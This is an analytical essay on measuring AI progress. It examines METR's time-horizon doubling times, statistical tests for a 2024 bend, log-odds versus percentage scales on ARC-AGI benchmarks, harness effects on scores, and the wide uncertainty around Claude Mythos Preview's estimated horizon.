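In version 1.1 of the chart, the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is log₂(320/3.5) ≈ 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. The line METR fitted to models since 2023 is steeper, with a doubling time of 131 days, because it also uses the models in between, and those from the first half of the period lie well below a straight line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

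In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For version 1.1, released in January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models. The table gives the doubling time and the implied annual growth for each version and starting year.

| Version | Models since 2019 | Models since 2023 | Models since 2024 |
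|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 196 days (3.6 times a year) | 165 days (4.6 times) | 109 days (10 times) |
| 1.1 | 196 days (3.6 times a year) | 131 days (6.9 times) | 89 days (17 times) |

The often-quoted doubling time of about four months is for models since 2023, with a 95% range of 107 to 161 days. For models since 2024, it is about three months. The two versions give exactly the same doubling time over the whole period, partly because METR didn't re-estimate the models from before 2023 and used their old horizons in both.

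Most of the models since 2023 are the same in both versions, so the change from 165 to 131 days comes more from the new tasks than from new models. With the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. This lowered the left end of the trend line and raised the right end, making it steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and therefore have a slightly different trend.

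The starting year matters even more. A shorter doubling time for later starts is what one would expect from a bend, but a jump can produce it too. Suppose that reasoning models brought a one-off gain of one doubling in September 2024. The window from January 2024 to November 2025 is 1.9 years long, and the jump comes 37% of the way through it. By the earlier formula for the effect of a jump, the extra slope is

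6 × 0.37 × 0.63 × 1 / 1.9 ≈ 0.74 doublings a year

A doubling time of 89 days is 4.1 doublings a year. Without the jump, there would be about 3.4 a year, or one every 108 days.

Even people close to the data found it hard to estimate the recent doubling time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put it in August 2025 at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January 2026 it was still unclear whether the recent doubling time was shorter than the long-run one.

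METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the updated set of tasks includes much longer ones. Citing The Information, Faisal adds that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. These two figures are consistent, since going from Opus 4.5's five hours to a 40-hour week takes three doublings, or about 11 months at that rate, which leads from November 2025 to October 2026.

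Doubling times of seven, four and 3.6 months are not good evidence of a steady acceleration. The latest figure, about 110 days, is shorter than version 1.1's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 but longer than its doubling time for models since 2024. The tasks have also changed again, and the last change of tasks moved the doubling time by 34 days, more than the 21-day difference between 131 and 110.

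### METR's case for an exponential

METR fitted linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves to the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The exponential curve fitted much better than the other two.

The comparison convincingly rules out linear growth, since the horizon rose from about two seconds to just under an hour. It is less useful for judging whether the trend bends, because none of the three curves can change its rate at a breakpoint and the data ended before most of the models on the faster trend came out.

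METR also considered an S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. METR rejects it because growth in the horizon shows no sign of slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about the ceiling. The formula shows why. With a ceiling L, a growth rate r and a midpoint t₀, the curve is

horizon = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Far below its ceiling L, a logistic curve with midpoint t₀ is almost exactly L·e^(r(t − t₀)). Doubling L and moving the midpoint later by one doubling time leaves that expression unchanged. If the horizon is a few hours and doubles every seven months, we can't tell from the data whether the ceiling is 1,000 hours, or 2,000 hours with a midpoint seven months later.

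This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the chart. There may still be one, and Ge and colleagues could be right that the present trend is the middle of an S-curve.

### Two lines or one

The LessWrong post that put the change of trend in February or March 2024 fitted the record-setting models with one line and with two joined lines, on the logarithmic scale, and compared the fits by BIC. For least-squares fits that score is

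BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared residuals and k is the number of parameters. A second line adds two parameters, its slope and the date of the breakpoint. With 17 models, the number of record-setters in version 1.0, two lines win only if they reduce the sum of squared residuals by at least 28%. With the 11 record-setters in version 1.1, they have to reduce it by 35%.

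Two lines had the lower BIC. The author then removed a random 20% of the points, compared the fits again, and repeated this a few thousand times to see how often two lines still had the lower BIC. The author concluded that two lines clearly fit METR's data better.

One commenter objected that extra parameters always improve the fit, because an analyst can use them to hit the last point exactly. BIC penalizes extra parameters to prevent this, and the breakpoint wasn't near the last point anyway. Another commenter, who had worked on this kind of regression for years, warned that the date of a breakpoint is usually unstable, so the author published the distribution of estimated dates. The median was in late April 2024, and half of the estimates fell between late February and early May of that year, but 5% fell at the start of 2023 or earlier.

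The distribution has a sharp upper edge in mid-May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. In METR's January 2026 comparisons, that model's horizon was only 5 to 9 minutes, depending on the tasks and the testing software, so a line that had already turned upwards would probably pass well above it. This one low score may keep the estimated breakpoint from coming any later.

A third objection was that BIC is an arbitrary way to choose between one line and two. The commenter preferred to start from subjective odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of one line, and update them by how well each option predicts the data. In practice the two methods are close, because a BIC lower by Δ multiplies the odds in that option's favour by about e^(Δ/2). Someone who starts at 4 to 1 in favour of one line should switch to two once the two-line BIC is lower by more than about 2.8.

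Leaving out points is a fair test of whether the bend depends on one or two models. It can't detect errors that all the models share, such as wrong lengths for some of the tasks, because those errors remain in every subset. The two lines were also compared only with a single straight line, so they could fit better even if the true path were a smooth curve.

### Four curves for the same horizons

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, replaces METR's two fits with a single Bayesian model that estimates task difficulty, the ability of the AI models and the trend in ability together. A task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of its length plus a task-specific random amount, because some two-hour tasks are much harder than others. The reanalysis tests four smooth curves for the trend in ability, which are a straight line (meaning exponential growth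 in horizons), a quadratic, a power law that can accelerate or slow down, and a saturating curve that levels off.

All four curves fitted version 1.1 about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out one at a time differed by at most about 6 points. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's own figure for models since 2023.

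The forecasts were far apart. The table gives the average dates at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and then 125 years, with 95% ranges. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures group's forecast of when AI could automate coding.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
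| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either threshold.

Going from a one-month time horizon to a 125-year one is a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, that takes 45 months, close to the 46 months between the straight line's dates for the two horizons. The quadratic makes the same increase in 25 months, so its doubling time averages 2.4 months over that period.

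(The dates seem to count a month as about 730 hours, around the clock. On the straight line, Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would grow to a working month of 167 hours by about September 2027, a year before the date in the table. Readers should keep this in mind when comparing these dates with METR's "working week".)

Curves that nearly match over past data can differ widely later. Suppose a straight line on the logarithmic scale covers 2.7 years, roughly the time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, and a quadratic meets it at both ends but falls half a doubling below it in the middle. Within that period the two never differ by more than a factor of 1.4. Such a small difference is easy to miss, since the 95% range for Opus 4.5 alone, from 170 to 729 minutes, spans a factor of 4.3. Two years after the last point, the quadratic is 6 times as high as the line, and after four years it is about 160 times as high.

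The reanalysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the author's starting assumption, so the data contained no information about it. The data did contain some evidence about which way the trend bends. The power law could bend either way, and the fit bent it upwards, so version 1.1 does not support the idea that exponential growth had begun to slow.

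### Replies from METR

A METR staff member replied that the data go back to 2019 and that most of the four curves would probably fit the earlier models badly. The staff member guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. The objection was reasonable, since a longer series should help distinguish the curves. But when the author added the older models, the four scores were even closer, within about 3 points of each other.

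Adding them also revealed what the author calls a well-known kink, at about the point where version 1.1's data become dense. All four smooth curves fit it poorly. The author thought two lines with a breakpoint near o1 looked better by eye than one line, but didn't fit them because the computation was slow. The reanalysis therefore doesn't contradict the two-line result. It shows that there are too few newer data points to determine whether growth has kept accelerating since the kink.

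The reanalysis also argues that an 80% horizon depends on whether it is calculated for a task of average difficulty for its length or for a task picked at random. The two horizons are the same at 50% success, but at 80% the horizon for a random task is much shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the statistical model with a straight trend gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for an average task and 0.8 minutes for a random one. METR's published figure was about 15 minutes.

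The author said that METR's method assumes a task of average difficulty, but withdrew the claim after a METR staff member explained that the logistic curve is fitted to all the tasks of each length, including the hard ones. For the newest model in the data, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, between the reanalysis's estimates of 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task.

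This disagreement hardly affects the question of a bend, because it multiplies every horizon by about the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, this lowers the whole line without changing its slope. The drop from 21 minutes to 0.8 minutes is a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, the line reaches every threshold 20 months later. The reanalysis's two straight-line dates for a one-month horizon at 80% success, February 2029 and October 2030, are also 20 months apart.

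A statistician who does some work for METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis had mixed tasks that people had completed with tasks whose length METR could only estimate. The statistician recalled hearing that, for tasks with both a measured and an estimated length, only 60% of the estimates came within a factor of three of the measurement. Estimates are most common among the long tasks used to test the newest models. Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had human times for only 5.

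### Errors in the human times

METR treats the length of each task as known exactly and leaves failed human attempts out of the average. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much the uncertainty in those lengths matters by including it in the estimates of time horizons and doubling times.

The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

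Because the scale is logarithmic, if every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every horizon rises by log₂ 2.3 ≈ 1.2 doublings and the slope stays the same. With a doubling time of 131 days, this error would put a forecast of when the horizon reaches a fixed length off by about five months, but it wouldn't affect a forecast of how fast the horizon grows.

An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger professionals attempt the harder tasks, which the public data can't test. Their times would then be shorter than an ordinary professional's. Suppose there is no error for 4-minute tasks, but it rises steadily to a factor of two for 16-hour tasks. Correcting it would increase the number of doublings between those lengths from 7.9 to 8.9, so a measured doubling time of 131 days would really be 116.

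A steady error of this kind would change the line's slope without bending it. It could create a false bend only if it began at a particular task length. One possibility is the range from about 2 to 30 minutes of human time, where Nguyen and Fithian estimate that tasks hardly get harder for AI. The best models passed through most of that range in 2024.

### What joining the points would add

METR's chart is good evidence that horizons have doubled faster since about 2024 than they did before. The shorter doubling times for later starting years, the two-line fit and the kink in the Bayesian reanalysis all support this, but they aren't independent confirmations because they use the same horizons. Epoch AI's index, which draws on many other benchmarks, also has a break in April 2024. The evidence is much weaker on whether the change was only a bend, a jump with a bend, or the start of an acceleration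 that is still going on.

A reader who distrusts all the fitted curves might prefer to join the points with straight lines. The table covers four models that METR measured in both versions, each with a longer horizon than the one before. It gives the slope of the line between each model and the next as a doubling time.

| Segment | Days between releases | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
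|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 51 | 68 days | 50 days |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 204 days | 137 days |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 102 days | 188 days |
| Least-squares line through all four | – | 124 days | 120 days |

In version 1.0, progress seems to slow down after o3 and then speed up again. In version 1.1, the same four models seem to show a burst of progress followed by a steady slowdown. Only the tasks and the testing software changed between versions, and the fitted line barely moved.

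Even within version 1.1, each pair of neighbouring models has overlapping confidence intervals. The interval for o3 runs from 74 to 201 minutes, and GPT-5's runs from 117 to 480. Because all the models attempt the same tasks, they share part of the error, and that part cancels when they are compared. But the table shows that the remaining error can reverse the order of the segments.

The apparent slowdown didn't last either. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. According to Cotra, its horizon was about 12 hours, up from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5. On a line joining the two points, the horizon would double every two months. But the 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR marks anything above 16 hours as unreliable with the version 1.1 tasks. It added that warning in May 2026, along with the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview.

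The fitted line is steadier because its slope is a weighted average of the segments' slopes. For the four models in the table, the weights are 14%, 49% and 37%. If the estimate of GPT-5's horizon is too high, the segment before it is too steep and the segment after it is too flat, and most of the error cancels in the average. In a joined-point plot, the same error appears as a speed-up followed by a slowdown.

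## Jumps that depend on the vertical scale

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, but most benchmark charts show percentages. Even if every score were exact, the choice of scale could change which release looks like a jump and whether progress seems to be speeding up. The ARC-AGI puzzles are a good example because scores on two versions have recently gone from almost zero to nearly 100%.

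### ARC-AGI-2 in percentages and log-odds

The ARC Prize Foundation designs its puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. When François Chollet and colleagues described the benchmark in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By December, the best verified score for a commercial model was 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). GPT-5.5 reached 85.0% in April 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists later records.

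An alternative to the percentage is the *log-odds*. If p is the share of puzzles solved,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about +1 and 27% has about −1. In the formula behind the ECI, the log-odds of a model's expected score are α(C − D), so they rise linearly with the model's capability, C. If that formula is right, a steady rise in capability appears as a straight line on a log-odds scale and as an S-curve on a percentage scale.

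The table gives both scales, with monthly rates measured from the row above.

| Model | Date | Score | Log-odds | Points a month | Log-odds a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3% | −3.48 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 37.6% | −0.51 | 5.8 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 85.0% | 1.73 | 9.5 | 0.45 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 89.2% | 2.11 | 2.1 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 | Jul 2026 | 92.5% | 2.51 | 3.3 | 0.40 |
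| GPT-6 | Sep 2026 | 95.0% | 2.94 | 1.3 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | 95.8% | 3.13 | 0.4 | 0.09 |

A least-squares straight line through the percentages accounts for 93% of their variance, but it gives a score of 110% for November 2026. An S-curve, fitted as a straight line through the log-odds, gives 98% for that month and cannot exceed 100%.

Joining the percentages suggests a breakthrough in the winter of 2025–26, followed by a stall. In log-odds, the first two segments are almost equally steep, so the apparent breakthrough disappears. The slowdown after April remains but is milder. The average rate after April is about two-fifths of the rate before in log-odds, compared with about a fifth in percentages.

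The choice between extending a straight line and an S-curve would have mattered to a forecaster in November 2025 who had only the first two scores. The line gives 66% for April 2026, and the curve gives 88%. GPT-5.5 scored 85.0%. By November 2026 both forecasts were too high, with the line at 107% and the curve at 99.6%.

These seven scores leave out some records, and the gaps matter most on the steepest segment. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think already had 84.6% when GPT-5.5 took the record, so nearly all of that segment's rise happened before April. GPT-5.5 added only 0.4 points, but it cut the cost per puzzle from $13.62 to $1.87, a change neither scale shows.

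Log-odds exaggerate small changes in score near the ends of the scale. A small change Δp in the score p changes the log-odds by about Δp / (p(1 − p)), which becomes very large as p approaches 0 or 1. On a test with 100 puzzles, going from 50 correct answers to 51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 98 to 99 adds 0.70. A single lucky answer near the top can therefore look like a month or two of progress.

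The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. On the older ARC-AGI-1, ten entries in ARC Prize's list between June and November 2026 scored exactly 98.5%, and none scored higher. This looks like a ceiling, perhaps caused by a few faulty or ambiguous puzzles. If ARC-AGI-2 had a ceiling of 97%, and we calculated log-odds from each score as a share of that ceiling, the rate after April would be 70% of the earlier rate instead of 42%. A ceiling may therefore explain much of the remaining slowdown.

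Changing the scale can't correct for a model's familiarity with the test. ARC Prize suspects that models have trained on many similar puzzles. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's standard colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. ARC Prize can't tell how much such training helps, or whether it is intentional.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the false step

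ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal as well as reach it. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the score compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number a person needs. For each completed level,

level score = min(1.15, human actions / AI actions)²

The scoring can make steady improvement look like an acceleration. An unfinished level scores zero, and the testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as a person. If four successive models need 8, 4, 2 and 1 times as many actions as a person, each is twice as efficient as the one before, but they score 0%, 6%, 25% and 100%. Later levels also have more weight. A model that plays as efficiently as a person but finishes only the first three of a game's five levels gets 40% for that game, and the fifth level alone is worth 33%.

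A model plays through a *harness*, the software that shows it the game and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness lets each model carry its own notes forward. The next table shows successive best scores with that harness. The first score comes from the paper, the second from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the fifth from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz gives the last score and also reports 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

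| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 June | 1.5% | 1.0 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.78% | 6.3 | 1.71 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | 22.4 | 1.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 32.5 | 1.36 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 79% | 16.3 | 0.81 |

GPT-6 Astra's gain, which ARC Prize calls "a noticeable step-function change", is the largest in percentages but only the third largest in log-odds, behind GPT-5.6 Sol's in first place. A straight line fitted to the percentages doesn't help decide which model made the bigger jump, because it gives an impossible score of below −10% for March.

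Neither scale is clearly right for ARC-AGI-3 scores. Log-odds suit success rates, but these scores also depend on efficiency. However, ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The scores are therefore more like success rates than you would expect from the formula, which gives the log-odds some meaning.

GPT-6 Astra has a second score, 99.95%, from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features. This "provider adapter" keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's list of results puts this score in the same column as Opus 5's 30.16% from the standard harness. A line joining the two scores rises 70 points in 40 days, more than twice the 32.5-point rise on the standard harness. In log-odds, the false rise is six times the real one, 8.4 against 1.4.

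The mixed column also shows a false plateau after GPT-6, with the leading models scoring between 96% and 100%. On the standard harness, the best score rose from 62.7% to 79% over the same period. The 100% that GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the adapter can't appear on a log-odds chart, because its log-odds are infinite.

Many reports made a similar mistake by comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the same comparison.

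We can measure the harness's effect by changing it while keeping the model the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes such a test with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. That is a gain of 1.4 in log-odds, about as much as the step from Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra.

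Even within the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was time to test that model only at its "high" setting. At the setting with the same name, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8%, so part of the 32.5-point step may come from the extra reasoning. (On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the connected points are one model at different reasoning levels, plotted against cost. A rising line there has nothing to do with time.)

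ARC-AGI-2 has had the same problem. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself and 54% with a program from the company Poetiq that made it check and revise its answers. The program raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. In log-odds, the gain in score equals about two months of progress at the pace of that time.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness is fairer. ARC Prize wants to test every model under the same minimal conditions, and its paper gives a good reason to be wary of special harnesses. One built by researchers who had seen three of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. OpenAI replies that its customers use the same settings it does. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether the standard harness relied on an older interface that put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. A trend chart can use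 either harness but shouldn't mix them, as with versions of the ECI.

### A tenfold rise in time horizon

METR's scale has a similar problem even when the test conditions stay the same. On its chart, the step from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. In their October 2026 study, Nguyen and Fithian asked whether the two steps are equally hard for AI.

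METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve f:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α is the ability of the AI model. The curve f is a *spline*, made of short pieces that join smoothly. The fit requires only that f never falls. All 26 AI models in the study share the same f, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI.

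The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 25-minute task is therefore barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one, and progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of task length adds 1 unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only 0.2. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so going from 3 to 30 minutes requires ability to rise by 0.66 units, and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a rise of 3.3. If ability grows by one unit every six months, the first step takes four months and the second takes twenty. A chart of the true horizons would show a jump and then a slowdown, although ability grew steadily.

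Nguyen and Fithian tested the spline by dividing the 228 tasks into five groups, keeping related tasks together, and predicting each group from the other four. The spline predicted better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two versions are nearly identical for the strongest models, so the finding has little bearing on the newest points on METR's chart.

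The flat stretch probably did not cause the bend in METR's trend in 2024, when the best models were passing through it. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities α directly, without converting them into minutes. After a simple rescaling, these are almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), so the bend is present in the abilities too. A flat stretch in the middle has little influence because METR's method uses every task to place each model. METR's chart arguably shows ability more accurately than it shows time horizons.

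Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could become flat or steep again for tasks longer than those METR has now. A straight-line fit wouldn't reveal such a change.

### Nine points or a tripling

The same results look much less dramatic as raw accuracy. OpenAI's o3 completed about 66% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%. In version 1.0 of METR's chart, the models' time horizons were roughly 1.5, 2.3 and 4.8 hours. Accuracy rose five points from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 while the time horizon doubled, and nine points from o3 to Opus 4.5 while the horizon tripled.

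The range of task lengths explains the difference. If tasks were spread evenly over 16 doublings, from two seconds to about 36 hours, each doubling of the horizon would bring another sixteenth of the tasks within reach and add about 6 points to the score. METR's actual data show about the same gain per doubling. Charts of raw accuracy and of the logarithm of the horizon therefore have almost the same shape, and the explosive curve appears only when the vertical axis shows hours on a linear scale.

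On that axis, the rise from Opus 4.5's 5 hours to Opus 4.6's 12 hours is larger than all earlier progress put together, though few people would say the models themselves improved that much. The tripling is still more than an effect of arithmetic, because METR measured the human times, and the steady fall in success with the logarithm of those times is a finding about AI. A model that can handle tasks three times as long may be far more useful, or only slightly more useful if it still needs help with most real work.

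Raw accuracy on METR's tasks has a bend too. It rises faster once models pass about 25%, and roughly a quarter of the tasks are very short single actions. Most of the others need many steps. If a task has n steps and a model gets each right with probability s, its chance of finishing is

chance of success = sⁿ

Increasing s, the success rate per action, from 95% to 98% adds 3 points on single actions but raises the success rate on 20-step tasks from 36% to 67%. A steady gain in reliability could therefore make the score rise faster when models move from short tasks to long ones. This is a plausible alternative explanation for part of the 2024 bend, though nobody seems to have shown how large a part.

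### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same formula was central to an earlier argument about jumps in ability as models grow. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it. They collected many tasks on which accuracy stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply. Their charts plotted accuracy against the size of the model or the computing power used to train it, so they did not directly show progress over time.

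In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo attributed sudden jumps to the scoring. Many of the tasks gave credit only if the whole answer was right. If an answer has ten digits, raising the accuracy of each digit from 50% to 70% to 90% raises the share of perfect answers from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Giving credit for each correct digit turned many of the sudden rises into smooth ones.

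Later work found that scoring only partly explains these jumps. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted performance against a model's training loss, its average error in predicting text. On some tasks, models stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. That year, Schaeffer and colleagues also found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as to the right one.

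A smoother score can help a forecaster see a rise coming, but the rise still matters, because a person who needs a correct ten-digit number gets little benefit from one with nine correct digits.

### Do benchmark scores have units?

Some critics argue more broadly from cases like these that asking whether AI progress has sped up requires a scale on which equal distances mean equal amounts, as with seconds or kilograms. They say most benchmarks don't have one. A person who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test, for example, isn't 50% better at maths than a person who gets 4.

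The size of a jump depends partly on which tasks a benchmark includes. Suppose that 60 of a benchmark's 100 problems depend on one skill. A model that acquires the skill gains 60 points, but if the designer had included only 10 such problems, the same model would have gained 10. Combining many benchmarks, as the ECI does, doesn't fully solve this. Distances on the ECI depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. A different curve would stretch some parts of the index and compress others.

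If one accepts the argument in full, the slope of a trend line and the height of a step mean little. The order of the scores is still meaningful, because stretching the scale can't put a lower score above a higher one. The date when a model reaches a given score doesn't depend on the scale either. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 on 9 July 2026. Anthropic first beat that score 75 days later and Google 124 days later, whether the scores are plotted in percentages, log-odds or any other increasing scale. The date when a model first matched the human baseline is also the same on all these scales, provided that the test conditions are comparable.

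A sharp bend also depends less on the vertical scale than the critics' argument suggests. If g is a smooth increasing function that converts one scale into another, the slope on the new scale is g′(y) times the slope on the old one. The score y is the same just before and just after a sudden bend, so g′(y) cancels when one slope is divided by the other, and a sudden doubling of the rate is a doubling on both scales. Gradual acceleration, by contrast, can disappear when the scale changes, since a logarithm can turn it into a straight line. In practice, even the ratio of slopes at a sudden bend is only partly preserved, because analysts have to measure the slopes over many months, during which the scores change too much for g′(y) to cancel exactly.

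Comparing companies is a more practical check. If a distortion in the scale causes a bend, each company's line should bend at the same score, whatever the date. OpenAI's bend on the ECI began at about 129 points. Anthropic passed that level without a similar lasting change, and its later bend began at least 10 points higher. A distortion at one level of the index can't explain both bends, and it is a poor explanation for OpenAI's.

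## Claude Mythos Preview and the uncertainty of a single point

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, so they could secure their own software. On several charts the model was well above the earlier trend, but it was the last point, so nobody could yet tell whether it was an outlier, a jump or the start of a bend, as in the invented example with a high score at year two.

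### At least 16 hours

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The estimated 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out 61 days before Mythos Preview and had a horizon of about 12 hours. The table shows the segment joining the two models if it ends at the bottom of Mythos Preview's interval, at METR's estimate, or at the top of the interval.

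| Mythos Preview's horizon | Compared with Opus 4.6 | Slope of the last segment |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 29% shorter | Halves every 123 days |
| 16 hours | 33% longer | Doubles every 147 days |
| 55 hours | 4.6 times as long | Doubles every 28 days |

The same test results are therefore compatible with a setback, with progress slightly slower than METR's fitted trend, and with a breakthrough. The segment also starts from an uncertain point. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, so Mythos Preview's whole interval fits inside it. (Because both models attempted the same tasks, overlapping intervals don't make them equally good.)

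One could skip Opus 4.6 and project the trend from Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about 5 hours in November 2025. With METR's doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would have reached about 10 hours by 7 April. Mythos Preview's 16 hours would then be about 12 weeks early, but the interval runs from a month late to ten months early.

The 80% horizon seemed to show a clearer jump. gentic.news reported a claim, based on a tweet, that Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was more than twice the next best model's. The tweet didn't give the number of hours or name the other model. Flare's *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at three hours, which is well within the range of METR's tasks.

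But an 80% horizon also depends on how often a model fails at much easier tasks. To test its method, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes and fitted the curve again. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A new model could therefore nearly double the 80% horizon by making fewer mistakes on easy tasks, without being any better at long ones. Some of Mythos Preview's lead may have come from fewer such mistakes.

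### How saturation widens the interval

When models saturate an ordinary benchmark, their scores end up close together. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation widens its uncertainty interval instead.

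For a model with a ten-minute horizon, METR has many tasks both shorter and longer than that. But when a model solves most of the longest tasks, its fitted success curve falls to 50% only beyond nearly all the data, so the estimated horizon depends much more on the curve's slope.

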